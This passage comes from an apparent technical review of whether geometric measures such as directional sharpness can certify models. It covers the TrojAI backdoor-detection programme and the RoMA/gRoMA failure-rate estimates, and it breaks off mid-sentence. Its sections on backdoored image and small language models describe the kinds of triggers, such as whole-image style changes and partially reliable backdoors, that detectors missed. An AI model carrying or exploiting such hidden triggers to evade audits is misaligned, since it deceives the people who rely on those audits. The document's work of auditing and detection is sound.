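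Adding the same vector to every class's row of output weights also leaves every prediction unchanged, because the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, ignores any amount added equally to all of them. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) shows that such shifts can raise a common approximation to relative flatness, a sharpness measure for the last layer, without limit. Even the standard convention of setting one class's row to zero doubles the approximation's value on average, compared with rows that average zero. Magnitude-aware sharpness has a similar weakness, since it allows larger changes to larger weights. Subtracting the average row before the calculation removes the dependence on these shifts.

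In a transformer, attention scores depend on two weight matrices only through their product, so multiplying one by any invertible matrix and compensating in the other leaves the scores unchanged. Magnitude-aware sharpness corrects for multiplication by a single number, but not for transformations that mix the columns. In *Hide & Seek*, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025) argue that existing measures fail on transformers for this reason. They redefine sharpness on a space in which all equivalent settings of the weights count as one point.

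### Directional sharpness

Tan and colleagues designed directional sharpness for certification. They argue that a single perturbation can miss a narrow flat pocket with steep ground next to it, whereas a series of perturbations can push the model out of the pocket. Their metric borrows its steps from SAM, which avoids the costly search for the worst perturbation by moving in the direction of the gradient, where the loss initially rises fastest. To a first approximation, the sharpness is then the radius times the length of the gradient. The magnitude-aware form first multiplies each entry of the gradient by the size of its weight:

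s = ρ‖T∇L(w)‖

The auditor works on a copy of the model and proceeds as follows.

1. Draw a small random batch of training examples using the public seed.
2. Compute the loss ℓₜ and the sharpness sₜ of the current weights on that batch.
3. Apply one SAM step, which computes the gradient at the perturbed weights and uses it to update the original ones.
4. Repeat from the updated weights with a new batch, for T rounds in total.
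5. Compute the fluctuation of the series:

F = standard deviation of log(sₜ²/ℓₜ + c) over the T rounds

The small constant c avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Tan and colleagues use batches of 16 images, ten rounds, a radius of 0.05 and a learning rate of 0.0001 unless they state otherwise. A low F counts as evidence of good generalisation.

F measures how unsteady the sharpness is relative to the loss. A model whose ratio sₜ²/ℓₜ stayed constant would score 0, however high the ratio was. In the earlier example of a dishonest provider, the model trained with SAM scored 1.12, and the one trained with the standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), scored 5.71. If the logarithm is natural, the ratio typically lies within a factor of about 3 of its geometric mean for the SAM model and within a factor of about 300 for the SGD model.

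### What the theorems establish

A minimum is SAM-stable if, from any starting point close to it, SAM's steps keep the expected loss below a fixed multiple of the starting loss. Tan and colleagues' first theorem assumes, among other things, that the model is close enough to the minimum for a linear approximation to hold. It shows that if the minimum is SAM-stable, then at every step the expected squared sharpness stays below a constant times the initial training loss. Exponential growth in the expected squared sharpness therefore proves that the minimum is unstable.

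A pass relies on the opposite inference, from steady readings to a stable minimum, which the theorem doesn't justify. Stability covers every nearby starting point and all later steps, but an audit follows one path for five or ten steps, and a model could stay steady that long and diverge afterwards. The evidence linking stability to generalisation also comes from experiments, not from the theorem.

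The theorem also fits the metric poorly. Its proof uses a lemma showing that the expected squared sharpness stays between two fixed multiples of the training loss, at both stable and unstable minima. So if sharpness grows exponentially at an unstable minimum, the loss must grow too. Directional sharpness divides one by the other, which would cancel much of the growth that reveals the instability. Tan and colleagues chose the ratio because it correlated slightly better with generalisation in their experiments.

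Their second theorem explains why small batches can reveal what the full training set hides. Suppose half the examples push a weight up and the other half push it down, all with gradients of size 1. The average gradient is zero, so sharpness computed on all the data is zero. But a random batch of 16 rarely splits evenly, and its typical sharpness is ρ/4. For a batch of size B that is small compared with the training set, the general result is approximately

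S_B² − S² ≈ (ρ²/B) · G · (1 − k)

S_B is the root-mean-square sharpness over random batches, S is the sharpness on the full data, and G is the average squared length of the individual examples' gradients. The coherence k is the squared length of the average gradient divided by G. It is 1 if all examples have the same gradient and 0 if the gradients cancel out. Smaller batches widen the difference between S_B and S.

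Tan and colleagues assume that faulty training leaves a model with low coherence, and cite earlier work on backdoors and memorisation to support this. But low coherence can't be the whole explanation, because at an exact minimum the average gradient is zero, so coherence is zero for both sound and faulty models unless every individual gradient vanishes. G, the size of the individual gradients, could distinguish them. The theorem also describes the level of sharpness in a single batch, while the metric measures how much sharpness varies across several batches.

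The same cancellation undermines a robustness certificate that Walter and colleagues published in 2026. They used the approximation to relative flatness to bound how much a small change in the input can raise the loss, and assumed that a minimum of the average loss is also a minimum of the loss on each example. Opazo gives a counterexample with three identical inputs, two labelled 1 and one labelled 0. The best model assigns label 1 a probability of 2/3. The three examples' gradients sum to zero, but none is zero. Moving the input from 1 to 0.99 raises the loss on an example labelled 1 by over 210 times the certificate's bound.

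Opazo also tested five trained ResNets on 2,048 CIFAR-10 images. Changing the penultimate layer's activations by up to 0.3%, in the direction that initially raises the loss fastest, increased the loss by more than the certificate's main term for every network and image. Opazo's corrected bound held in every case. It was close to the true increase for tiny changes but typically 38 times too high for changes of 1%, so a test based on it would produce many false failures.

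### The correlation study

The main evidence for directional sharpness is the study of 1,152 image classifiers. Tan and colleagues trained three sizes of VGG network on CIFAR-10 and a WideResNet on CIFAR-100, using four optimisers and varying the learning rate, weight decay, batch size and dropout. They trained each network until its loss reached 0.01, discarding any that took more than 200 epochs. The full grid of settings also comes to 1,152, so either every network reached that loss in time or the correlations come from fewer than 1,152 models.

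They compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. With batches of 16 and five rounds, directional sharpness reached a τ of 0.702 with the generalisation gap. The best static measure, magnitude-aware worst-case sharpness on the full training set, reached 0.577. If there are no ties, directional sharpness puts about 85% of pairs in the right order and the static measure about 79%. Directional sharpness took 0.29 seconds to calculate, compared with 210 seconds for worst-case sharpness and 0.92 seconds for accuracy on the full test set.

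Pooling two datasets and several architectures can inflate such a correlation, because a metric may only separate CIFAR-10 models from CIFAR-100 models. So Tan and colleagues also report the granulated version of Kendall's coefficient, which compares models that differ in one training setting at a time. This coefficient was 0.694 for directional sharpness and 0.552 for the static measure, so the advantage doesn't come from pooling alone.

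The choice of optimisers in the grid may still favour the metric. Two of the four were SAM and its magnitude-aware variant, and the metric probes each model with steps of the same kind. In the pair of models trained with SAM and SGD, the generalisation gaps were fairly close, but the SGD model's directional sharpness was five times that of the SAM model. A SAM-trained model has already adapted to these steps, so the score may partly reflect how the provider trained the model. That helps to catch a provider who falsely claims to have used SAM, but in a general test of quality, a sound model trained another way might fail.

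Static sharpness ranked that pair wrongly because it was higher for the SAM model. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams, 2025) reports a similar pattern in large image-classification experiments. SAM, weight decay and data augmentation often led to sharper minima, which could coincide with better generalisation, calibration and robustness. In simpler tasks, a tighter decision boundary raised sharpness even when the model generalised perfectly.

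### Where flatter models generalise worse

Andriushchenko and colleagues provide the broadest counter-evidence. They found support for neither the strong hypothesis, that sharpness correlates highly with generalisation, nor the weak one, that the flattest models generalise well even if some sharp ones do too. A pass mark depends only on the weak hypothesis, because a test that passes flat models produces false passes only if some of those models generalise poorly.

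They compared magnitude-aware sharpness with test error, always among models with the same architecture and training set. A positive correlation means flatter models tend to make fewer errors.

| Models | Result |
|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | correlation near zero or negative |
| 72 image classifiers based on CLIP, a pretrained vision and language model | no useful prediction on ImageNet; negative correlation on three shifted versions of it |
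| 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with different random seeds | correlation of at most 0.04 |
| 200 ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 | strong correlation only among models with the same data augmentation |
| 200 vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 | no strong positive correlation; −0.68 in one version |

The BERT models, for example, differed in a way that sharpness does not detect. They all performed about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% on one set of examples designed to defeat shortcuts.

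Sharpness had worked before on the same kind of model as the ResNet-18 networks. A pass mark might make sense among models that share a training recipe, but it could misjudge models trained with a different one. Tan and colleagues' evidence comes mostly from convolutional networks on small images, and their only language models are small GPT-2-style ones. Andriushchenko and colleagues did not test directional sharpness. It is therefore unknown whether directional sharpness does better than static sharpness on large transformers.

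Andriushchenko and colleagues think that sharpness often reflects the learning rate. Higher learning rates tend to produce flatter minima and can help when a network trains from scratch, but in fine-tuning they can damage the model's pretrained features. This would explain why the flatter CLIP models did worse on shifted data.

They also analyse a linear model in which each coefficient is the product of two weights. With a suitable scaling, the average rise in loss over random perturbations depends on the sum of the coefficients' sizes, while the worst-case rise depends on the largest coefficient. A low sum is a good sign if only a few inputs matter, and a low maximum is a good sign if many inputs each matter a little. So the right definition of sharpness depends on the data, and an auditor may not know which case applies.

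A theorem that bounded the error of every model below a given sharpness would directly justify a pass mark. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) shows that, for a class of networks that includes simple ReLU networks, any such bound is too loose to rule anything out once the permitted trace of the Hessian exceeds a certain level.

### Larger perturbations and a second metric

Cheng and colleagues suggest that part of the problem comes from measuring sharpness too close to the trained weights and using it alone. They combine it with a measure of complexity and look at pairs of models in which one is both flatter and less complex than the other. They count a pair as a contradiction if the flatter, less complex model has the larger generalisation gap. By chance, about half of these pairs would be contradictions.

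The size of the perturbation made a large difference. With the length of the weight vector as the complexity measure, ResNet-18 networks without batch normalisation (a step that standardises activations during training) gave contradictions in 49.5% of pairs when sharpness was measured as curvature at the minimum. Measuring sharpness with random changes of about half of each weight's size reduced the rate to 3.4%. In a group of vision transformers, with a different complexity measure, the same switch reduced it from 40.6% to 9.4%. A standard that specified sharpness without a perturbation size would leave out the choice that mattered most in this study.

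The most dependable complexity measure was the function norm, the size of a model's logits on a fixed set of inputs after subtracting each input's average logit. When Cheng and colleagues pooled several architectures and used large perturbations, the contradiction rate was 2.1% with the function norm and 29.9% with the length of the weight vector. The function norm depends only on outputs, so rewriting the weights in a way that preserves the outputs cannot change it, and an auditor can compute it without white-box access.

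The approach cannot rank two models when one is flatter but more complex than the other. When it can rank models, it still provides no pass mark for either quantity. For WideResNets without batch normalisation, no combination of metrics worked well, and large perturbations with the function norm still gave a contradiction rate of 31.3%.

### Language models

Sharpness has been studied much less in large language models, mainly because measuring it takes a lot of computation. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) notes that most experiments stop at around 10 million parameters, which leaves open how sharpness relates to a large model's performance in use. It proposes critical sharpness, a substitute that takes less computation and is based on the link between curvature and unstable training. *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization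 in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* found almost no earlier work on whether sharpness correlates with generalisation in LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning a language model by training small added matrices.

Flatness may also conflict with low loss during pre-training. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) describes a trade-off in which noisier training tends to find wider basins and less noisy training finds deeper ones, where the loss is lower. A strict limit on sharpness might therefore force a developer to accept a higher loss.

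## Testing whether a metric identifies faulty models

Most of the evidence for sharpness comes from correlations across models that researchers trained without planting faults. An auditor needs to know whether the metric gives faulty models bad scores. Researchers can test this by building faulty models on purpose. Tan and colleagues built a handful, and TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence community, built thousands.

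### Why correlation is a weak basis for a verdict

Across 1,152 classifiers, directional sharpness has a Kendall's τ of 0.702 with the generalisation gap. If there are no ties, it ranks about 15% of model pairs in the wrong order, or roughly 99,000 of 663,000. The coefficient doesn't show which pairs these are. The errors would hardly matter if they all involved models that generalise almost equally well. But the coefficient could be just as high if a few very poor models scored better than most good ones, and these poor models would pass the audit.

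Even a perfect correlation with the generalisation gap would not show that a metric detects backdoors. Ordinary data don't contain the attacker's trigger, so a backdoor may leave the gap unchanged, as Tan and colleagues note.

The correlation study follows the grid design of Jiang and colleagues, in which researchers pick a few values for each training setting and train a network for every combination. A single setting that affects both the measure and the generalization gap could produce the whole correlation. The granulated coefficient guards against this by comparing networks that differ in only one setting, then averaging the results across settings.

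A good average can also hide settings in which a measure fails, as Dziugaite and colleagues argued in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020). Suppose a measure has a coefficient of 0.9 for five settings and −0.3 for a sixth. The average is 0.70, but the measure would do worse than chance for an auditor whose models differ mainly in the sixth setting. Tan and colleagues varied six settings and reported only the average, 0.694. The mixed results of Andriushchenko and colleagues show that static sharpness does fail in this way.

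### Matched pairs

In a stronger design, the researcher trains a sound model and a faulty one, matches their accuracy on the auditor's usual test, and then checks whether the metric distinguishes them. If their accuracy differed, the metric could succeed just by identifying the less accurate model, which the auditor can already do without it.

Tan and colleagues ran five such tests with VGG-16 image classifiers on CIFAR-10. They report the sound model's score divided by the faulty model's score, so a ratio near 0 means the scores are far apart and a ratio of 1 means they are equal.

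| Test | The faulty model | Directional sharpness | Static sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy labels | trained with 10% wrong labels | 0.177 | 0.991 |
| Spurious features | trained with a coloured square on about half the images that gave away the class | 0.084 | 0.963 |
| Backdoor | trained with a trigger on 1% of the images | 0.061 | 0.587 |
| Quantisation | loses 2.5 points of accuracy when its weights are rounded to 4 bits, against 0.6 for the sound model | 0.240 | 0.812 |
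| Small test set | trained with 10% wrong labels, but as accurate as the sound model on 100 selected images | 0.289 | 0.560 |

Each ratio comes from only one pair of models. Tan and colleagues describe no repeats with other random seeds and report no spread, so it is unclear how much of each ratio is due to the fault and how much to chance differences between any two training runs.

The ratios may also exaggerate the contrast between the two metrics. Every static ratio is below 1, so static sharpness put all five pairs in the right order too. A ratio also depends on the scale of the metric. If an auditor squared every static score and the pass mark, each model would get the same verdict, but the static ratio in the last test would fall from 0.560 to 0.314, close to the 0.289 of directional sharpness. For an audit, the difference between sound and faulty models has to be large compared with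 the variation among sound models, and a single pair contains no information about that variation.

Two of the tests come close to repeating each other because both use wrong labels as the fault. In the noisy-label test, training stopped when the models reached 90% training accuracy, while in the small-test-set test it ran for 200 epochs. Directional sharpness separated the models clearly in both tests, with ratios of 0.177 and 0.289. Static sharpness gave ratios of 0.991 and 0.560, so its ability to detect wrong labels seems to depend heavily on how long training lasts.

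An appendix adds eight more pairs. When 1% to 7.5% of the labels were wrong, the ratio for directional sharpness ranged from 0.079 to 0.122. The ratio was 0.253 for a backdoor in a ResNet-18 and 0.016 for a subtler attack that crafts the poisoned images so that the backdoor survives retraining.

The last two pairs are four-layer language models, similar in design to GPT-2 but much smaller. One faulty model had learned a backdoor that worked 99.3% of the time, and the other had memorised 37.4% of the randomly altered sequences in its training data. Both were within half a percentage point of their sound counterparts on clean text. The ratios were 0.053 and 0.083, compared with 0.630 and 0.664 for static sharpness. These results extend the evidence from image classifiers to transformers, but they come from two pairs of very small models.

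### What the ratios leave out

A pass mark depends on the scores themselves, but Tan and colleagues report only ratios for these thirteen pairs. One mark may not suit them all. In the test with the subtler backdoor, the sound model was a ResNet-18 trained with SGD. If it had scored 5.71, like the SGD-trained VGG-16 in the earlier example of a dishonest provider, its faulty counterpart would have scored about 357. Because the metric uses logarithms, the underlying values would then have to vary by a factor of around 10¹⁵⁵, far more than the 32-bit numbers in ordinary training software can represent. Assuming the formula was the same, the sound ResNet must have scored much lower than 5.71. A pass mark that suits ResNets trained with SGD could therefore fail every VGG network trained the same way.

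The quantisation test adds to this doubt because its faulty model was an ordinary VGG-16 trained with SGD on clean data, while its sound model was a VGG-16 trained with SAM. The test therefore can't distinguish a metric that detects fragility under rounding from one that just gives better scores to models trained with SAM.

The tests also assume that the auditor has clean data. Tan and colleagues computed both metrics on the clean training set, even for models trained on corrupted versions of it. A provider who unknowingly trained on wrong labels would give the auditor those same labels. An auditor who had the correct labels could simply count the model's errors on the training images. After 200 epochs, the faulty model in the small-test-set experiment had probably memorised most of its wrong labels. If so, it would misclassify up to 10% of the clean training images, and the error count would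 reveal the fault.

Wrong labels, rather than geometry, might explain the metric's success. If 10% of the images have a memorised wrong label, about one in five random batches of 16 contains none of them, while others contain several. The loss and its gradient would then vary widely between batches, and so would the score. Computing the loss on the same batches would show whether directional sharpness adds anything beyond the loss itself.

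A metric of this kind would be most useful for detecting backdoors, since an auditor who doesn't know the trigger has no simple test to run instead. Four of the thirteen pairs involve backdoors, with ratios from 0.016 to 0.253.

### TrojAI

The largest test of backdoor detectors took place in TrojAI, a programme that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) announced in 2019. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the evaluations. The programme addressed the case of a buyer who has to decide whether to trust a finished model from an outside supplier. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the programme's final report, lists 19,264 trained models, about half of which contained a planted backdoor, or trojan.

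The evaluation went through a series of rounds, each with its own task and kinds of trigger, and worked as follows.

1. The evaluators trained sound and backdoored models and, in most rounds, divided them into a training set, a test set and a holdout set.
2. They published the training set, and research teams used it to build detectors.
3. Each team submitted its detector as a software package, which the evaluators ran on the test set in a virtual machine with no network connection.
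4. The evaluators published the scores but kept the test models secret. Teams could submit again roughly every 12 hours.
5. The evaluators ran selected detectors on the holdout set to check whether teams had learned about the test set through repeated submissions.

The evaluators also had to make the sound and backdoored models comparable. A network that consistently misclassifies one kind of image may have a backdoor or may just be badly trained, and a detector that finds errors would flag both. NIST therefore required high accuracy of both groups and made the models as resistant as it reasonably could to adversarial examples, which a detector can mistake for triggers. Some models also learned to ignore the trigger when it appeared in the wrong place, in the wrong colour or on the wrong class of image. Even so, Reese and colleagues report that false positives remained a major problem throughout.

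Most teams settled on one of two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights, sometimes using the eigenvalues of the Hessian, a matrix that many studies of sharpness also use. It is fast, and it worked best on small models when the team had reference models for comparison. It did less well on large, complex architectures, where a backdoor leaves only a faint trace. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave. It takes far more computation, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful method in the competition, especially as the models grew larger.

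### TrojAI's scores and the missing pass mark

The evaluators first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong answers, so teams spent much of their time adjusting their probabilities and clipping extreme values. The programme then switched to the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model higher than a randomly chosen sound one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

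In an image-classification round in February 2021, only two teams had detectors good enough for NIST's later analysis, with average AUCs of 0.902 and 0.912. Even a detector with a high AUC can pass many backdoored models, because AUC measures ranking and doesn't depend on any pass mark. For example, if a detector has an AUC of 0.90 and its scores for sound and backdoored models each follow a bell curve of the same width, a pass mark that fails 5% of sound models will pass about 43% of backdoored ones.

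### New models and new triggers

NIST tested whether detectors from three image-classification rounds also worked on models from the other rounds. In the second round, the team ARM-UCSD did well on that round's models but poorly on those from the first and third. Several second-round detectors from another team, Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, also worked on the first round's models, but none did well on the third's. The team's third-round detectors did well on models from the first and third rounds, and reasonably on those from the second. Reese and colleagues count this as progress because these detectors covered a wider range of models. But an auditor has to test models that developers build after the test is fixed, and neither team's second-round detectors did well on the later models.

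Detectors also tended to overfit the models they were trained on. For the February 2021 round, Perspecta-PurdueRutgers submitted three detectors that were very accurate on the published models but poor on the secret ones. Its next version did worse on the published models but better on the secret ones. Scores were not noticeably better on the test set than on the holdout set, so teams don't seem to have learned much about the test models from repeated submissions.

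Within a round, the choice of architecture made little difference, changing detection accuracy by about half a percentage point in February 2021. The detectors were far more sensitive to the learning rate, the number of epochs, the model's accuracy and the trigger's features. NIST based its analysis of that round on about 300 models, although some 900 million combinations of settings were possible.

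The kind of backdoor could matter even more. In a round on malware detection in Android apps, the best existing detection method the evaluators tried had an AUC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one way of constructing the trigger. Many trigger-inversion methods assume that a trigger is a compact patch, so they have difficulty with a colour filter over the whole image. FEUD, a tool designed to turn recovered triggers into recognisable pictures, has the same weakness. In a public competition, participants saw the tool's pictures and had to pick the right trigger from eight options. They succeeded 92% of the time for a clownfish patch, but averaged 12.5%, the rate expected from guessing, for the four triggers that changed the style of the whole image.

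Detectors had mixed results on backdoors that work only some of the time. In a question-answering round, the median drop in AUC was less than 0.05. In a round with large language models, four teams had a perfect AUC of 1.0 on the official test set. When the evaluators ran those teams' detectors on models whose backdoors worked less than 95% of the time, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. The official test set and the follow-up had only 12 large language models each.

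Large language models made up only 194 of the 19,264 models, about 1%, and the largest had 9 billion parameters. The evaluators built all of them by fine-tuning existing models, which makes weight analysis easier because a detector can compare their weights with those of the originals. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection methods are obsolete for today's largest language models, partly because there are too many possible text inputs to search.

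Models that haven't been sabotaged can still fail such tests because they learned shortcuts from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker could exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural trojans". Flagging one counts as a false fail if the audit is meant to detect sabotage, but not if it is meant to detect any exploitable weakness.

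### When geometry and accuracy disagree

Evaluators know the correct answer in a backdoor test because they planted the backdoor. Robustness tests may have no known answer, so a geometric measure can contradict the usual test without anyone knowing which is right. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne, 2026) describes such a case in 48 small networks that classify handwritten digits.

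They trained three of the networks normally and 45 on attacked images, using three kinds of attack at five strengths with three random seeds each. All three attacks use the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction to change the pixels to raise the loss fastest, but scale it differently. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel by the same amount, ε. The ℓ∞ attack, as they define it, changes the pixel with the largest gradient by ε and the others by less. The ℓ2 attack limits the total length of the change to ε.

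For each network, the test compared the activations for 1,000 clean test images with those for attacked versions of the same images. One geometric measure, displacement, is the average distance that an attack moves an image's activations, divided by the typical distance between two clean images. Another is the share of attacked images that still have their clean version among their ten nearest neighbours. Both measures are calculated from a three-dimensional map of the activations.

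When each network faced the attack it had trained on, the ℓ∞ networks lost the least accuracy and so looked the most robust, but they ranked last on the geometric measures. Averaged over all three attacks at the highest strength, their displacement was 0.233, the largest of the three defences, and only 30% of attacked images still had their clean version nearby. The networks trained on FGSM had the smallest displacement.

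Ismalej and colleagues attribute the disagreement to some attacks being harder to resist than others. At the same ε, an undefended network lost 23.2 percentage points of accuracy under FGSM but only 5.5 under the ℓ∞ attack. With 784 pixels, FGSM can make a change up to 28 times as long as the ℓ2 attack can. The ℓ∞ networks therefore did well against an easier attack.

The rankings by accuracy and displacement mostly match when all the networks face the same attack. Under FGSM at the highest strength, they are identical.

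| Network | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85.6 | 0.414 |
| Trained on the ℓ∞ attack | 72.1 | 0.300 |
| Trained on FGSM | 32.6 | 0.206 |

The only remaining difference between the two measures is how much they fell. Compared with the undefended network, ℓ∞ training reduced the loss of accuracy by 16% and the displacement by 28%. Ismalej and colleagues take this as evidence that the measures capture different aspects of robustness. But an attack can move an image's activations a long way without changing the network's answer, so a large displacement is not in itself a failure, and reducing it is not necessarily a benefit.

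Deciding which measure is right requires evidence independent of both. If the goal is for answers to stay correct under attack, researchers could take the networks that the two measures rank differently and attack them with methods that none of them was trained on. The attacks should all change the input by the same actual amount and search for the worst change over many steps, unlike the single-step attacks that Ismalej and colleagues used. The better measure is the one whose ranking predicts the results. Displacement would be worth adding to an audit only if it predicted failures that a well-designed accuracy test missed.

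### What a sound validation needs

A sound validation sets the pass mark first, then tests it on kinds of fault that weren't used to set it. For example, researchers could set a mark for directional sharpness using models trained with wrong labels or spurious features, then apply it to backdoored models. Splitting a collection of models at random is a weaker check, because each kind of fault then appears in both sets. TrojAI came closer to an auditor's situation by testing detectors across rounds, and detectors that had done well in their own round often failed in others.

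The validation should also include at least one network architecture that the researchers left out when they set the pass mark. It should include sound models from several training methods as well, so that it counts false fails. The number of models needed depends on the risk limit.

The metric also has to outperform tests that use the same access but need less computation. The obvious way to find a model that loses accuracy when rounded to 4 bits is to round the weights and measure the accuracy. For a model trained on wrong labels, an auditor can measure the loss on correctly labelled data. Tan and colleagues compared directional sharpness with plain loss only on a different task, distinguishing images that a model had trained on from images it had not seen. Directional sharpness had an AUC of 0.556 and loss had 0.490, so neither was much better than guessing.

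Finally, the researchers should publish every faulty model that passed, with its fault, architecture, score and the pass mark used. An AUC or an average ratio can't replace this list, because neither shows which faults go undetected. Tan and colleagues report thirteen pairs, all of which favour directional sharpness, but they set no pass mark, so none of the pairs could count as a false pass.

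## Choosing the pass mark

A pass/fail standard needs two numbers, and different people should choose them. An authority chooses the risk limit δ, the highest probability of failure it will accept. Engineers then look for a pass mark τ that keeps the probability of failure within this limit. Experiments can show that a pass mark is too lenient or too strict, but they can't show that a risk limit is wrong.

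In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a certification procedure that separates the two decisions. In the first stage, an authority publicly fixes δ and a range of input variations ε, such as the glare and lens scratches that a car's camera will encounter. The developer then estimates how often the system fails within that range, and the system passes only if an upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than δ. Levy and Perl compare the first stage to setting a speed limit, which accepts some accidents in return for mobility. They argue that a system's behaviour cannot determine δ and that the choice cannot be left to its developer.

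Their procedure uses only a system's outputs, not its weights or activations, so it is not a geometric audit, but it is still a useful model of how to get from a risk limit to a verdict. The developer's estimate and the authority's limit are both failure rates, so they can be compared directly. A geometric audit needs a further step to connect sharpness and effective dimension to δ, because neither is a failure rate.

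### How RoMA and gRoMA estimate a failure rate

The second stage uses two existing tools. The first, RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment), estimates how likely a random disturbance of one input is to make a classifier give a wrong answer with high confidence. Levy and Katz (2021) describe the following steps.

1. Make many copies of the input, each with random changes of at most ε per pixel.
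2. Run the copies through the network and record, for each, the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong class.
3. Check whether these values follow a bell curve, using the Anderson–Darling test, which is sensitive to extreme values.
4. If they don't, apply the Box–Cox transformation, which replaces each value x with (x^λ − 1)/λ for a suitable λ, and repeat the check. If the values fail again, stop and return no score.
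5. Use the mean and standard deviation to calculate the probability that a new copy stays below a chosen confidence cut-off c.

Levy and Katz write δ for the cut-off c. Levy and Perl use δ for both the cut-off and the risk limit, which are unrelated.

In one example, Levy and Katz made 10,000 altered copies of a CIFAR-10 image. The network's highest confidence in a wrong class averaged 0.499 across the copies, with a standard deviation of 0.059, and the cut-off was 0.6. They report that the cut-off lies 1.741 standard deviations above the mean, which gives a robustness score of 95.91%. (Their rounded figures give 1.71 and 95.7%.) At that score, about 400 copies should exceed the cut-off, so counting them would also have worked.

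The bell curve matters when failures are too rare to count, but it is also hardest to check in those cases. A probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to six standard deviations from the mean, and 10,000 samples usually contain nothing beyond four. Confidence scores lie between 0 and 1, so they cannot follow a bell curve exactly. Passing the Anderson–Darling test means only that there was no clear deviation from a bell curve in the sampled values. Before the transformation, the values passed for 1,282 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Levy and Perl also warn that random sampling can miss a small region of inputs where the network fails badly, which would inflate the score.

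RoMA covers one input at a time. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, extend it to a whole class of inputs, such as all images of ships. Their tool draws a sample of images from the class, runs RoMA on each one that the network classifies correctly, and averages the scores. It then limits the sampling error with Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent values between 0 and 1, the probability that the true average is worse than the sample average by t or more is at most

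exp(−2nt²)

In their test on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with 100 images per class, scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes. They allowed an error of five percentage points and calculated that the chance of exceeding it was below 0.16% for every class. But that margin is more than ten times the estimated failure rates, which are all below 0.5%, and much wider than the 0.39-point gap between the best and worst classes.

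The 0.16% figure is also doubtful. For 100 images with values anywhere between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a probability of exp(−0.5), or 61%. Levy and colleagues got a much smaller probability by assuming that all the scores lie within five standard deviations, as estimated from the scores themselves, but the inequality requires limits that are certain to hold. An unusual image on which the network is very fragile would score outside the assumed limits, and a sample of 100 could easily miss it.

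The average also leaves out images that the network misclassifies without any disturbance. This network misclassified 6.3% of ordinary test images. An authority that wants to limit all errors would have to count these errors too.

The best evidence for RoMA comes from comparisons with exact counts. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (2025) reports that RoMA's scores were within 1% of the exact values for every model where exact counting finished within 24 hours. According to Levy and Perl, exact counting is feasible only for small networks, such as aircraft collision-avoidance models with 300 neurons. An error of one percentage point may be acceptable if the risk limit is 10%, but it is ten million times a risk limit of 10⁻⁹.

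### The aviation example

Levy and Perl illustrate their procedure with the camera system of an automatic emergency brake. They borrow the risk limit from aviation, where a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour. They note that Hoeffding's inequality lets the developer calculate the necessary sample size in advance for this limit and 99% confidence, but they don't give the result. For the upper bound to be as low as 10⁻⁹, the margin t can be no larger than 10⁻⁹, even if the observed failure rate is zero. This requires

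n = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ samples

At 1,000 images per second, the test would take about 73 million years.

A direct test, in which the developer runs the system on independent inputs and counts failures, needs far fewer trials. If the true failure rate were 10⁻⁹, the probability of seeing no failures in n trials would be (1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ, which drops to 1% after about 4.6 × 10⁹ trials. At the same speed, that would take 53 days. If one trial failed, the developer would need about 6.6 × 10⁹ trials in total. The inputs would also have to be billions of independent driving situations, not variations on a few photographs.

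The choice of statistical bound makes a large difference even at modest risk limits.

| Risk limit δ | Samples with Hoeffding's inequality | Samples in a direct test |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23,026 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2.3 million | 4,603 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 4.6 × 10⁹ |

Both columns assume 99% confidence and no observed failures. After 1,000 trials without a failure, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 4.8% on the failure rate, while the exact calculation behind the direct test gives 0.46%. With a risk limit of 1%, the same results would pass only under the exact calculation. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is conservative and could lead developers to abandon systems that are safe enough.

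The units also differ, because the aviation limit applies to an hour of operation and gRoMA estimates a failure rate per disturbed image. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If misreading any one of them could cause the failure, the limit per image would be about 10⁻¹⁴.

Levy and Perl do suggest a way to divide the risk among different causes:

ω₁P₁ + ω₂P₂ + … ≤ δ

Each P is the probability of failure under one condition, such as glare, scratches or sensor noise, and each weight ω describes how often the system encounters that condition. The weights could convert rates per image into a rate per hour, but the example gives no values for the glare and scratch weights. It shows how an authority could write such a requirement, but includes no measurements of a braking system to show that a real one could meet it.

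### Calibrating the pass mark on reference models

For a geometric metric, the failure that δ limits is a false pass. If low scores are good, the pass mark must satisfy

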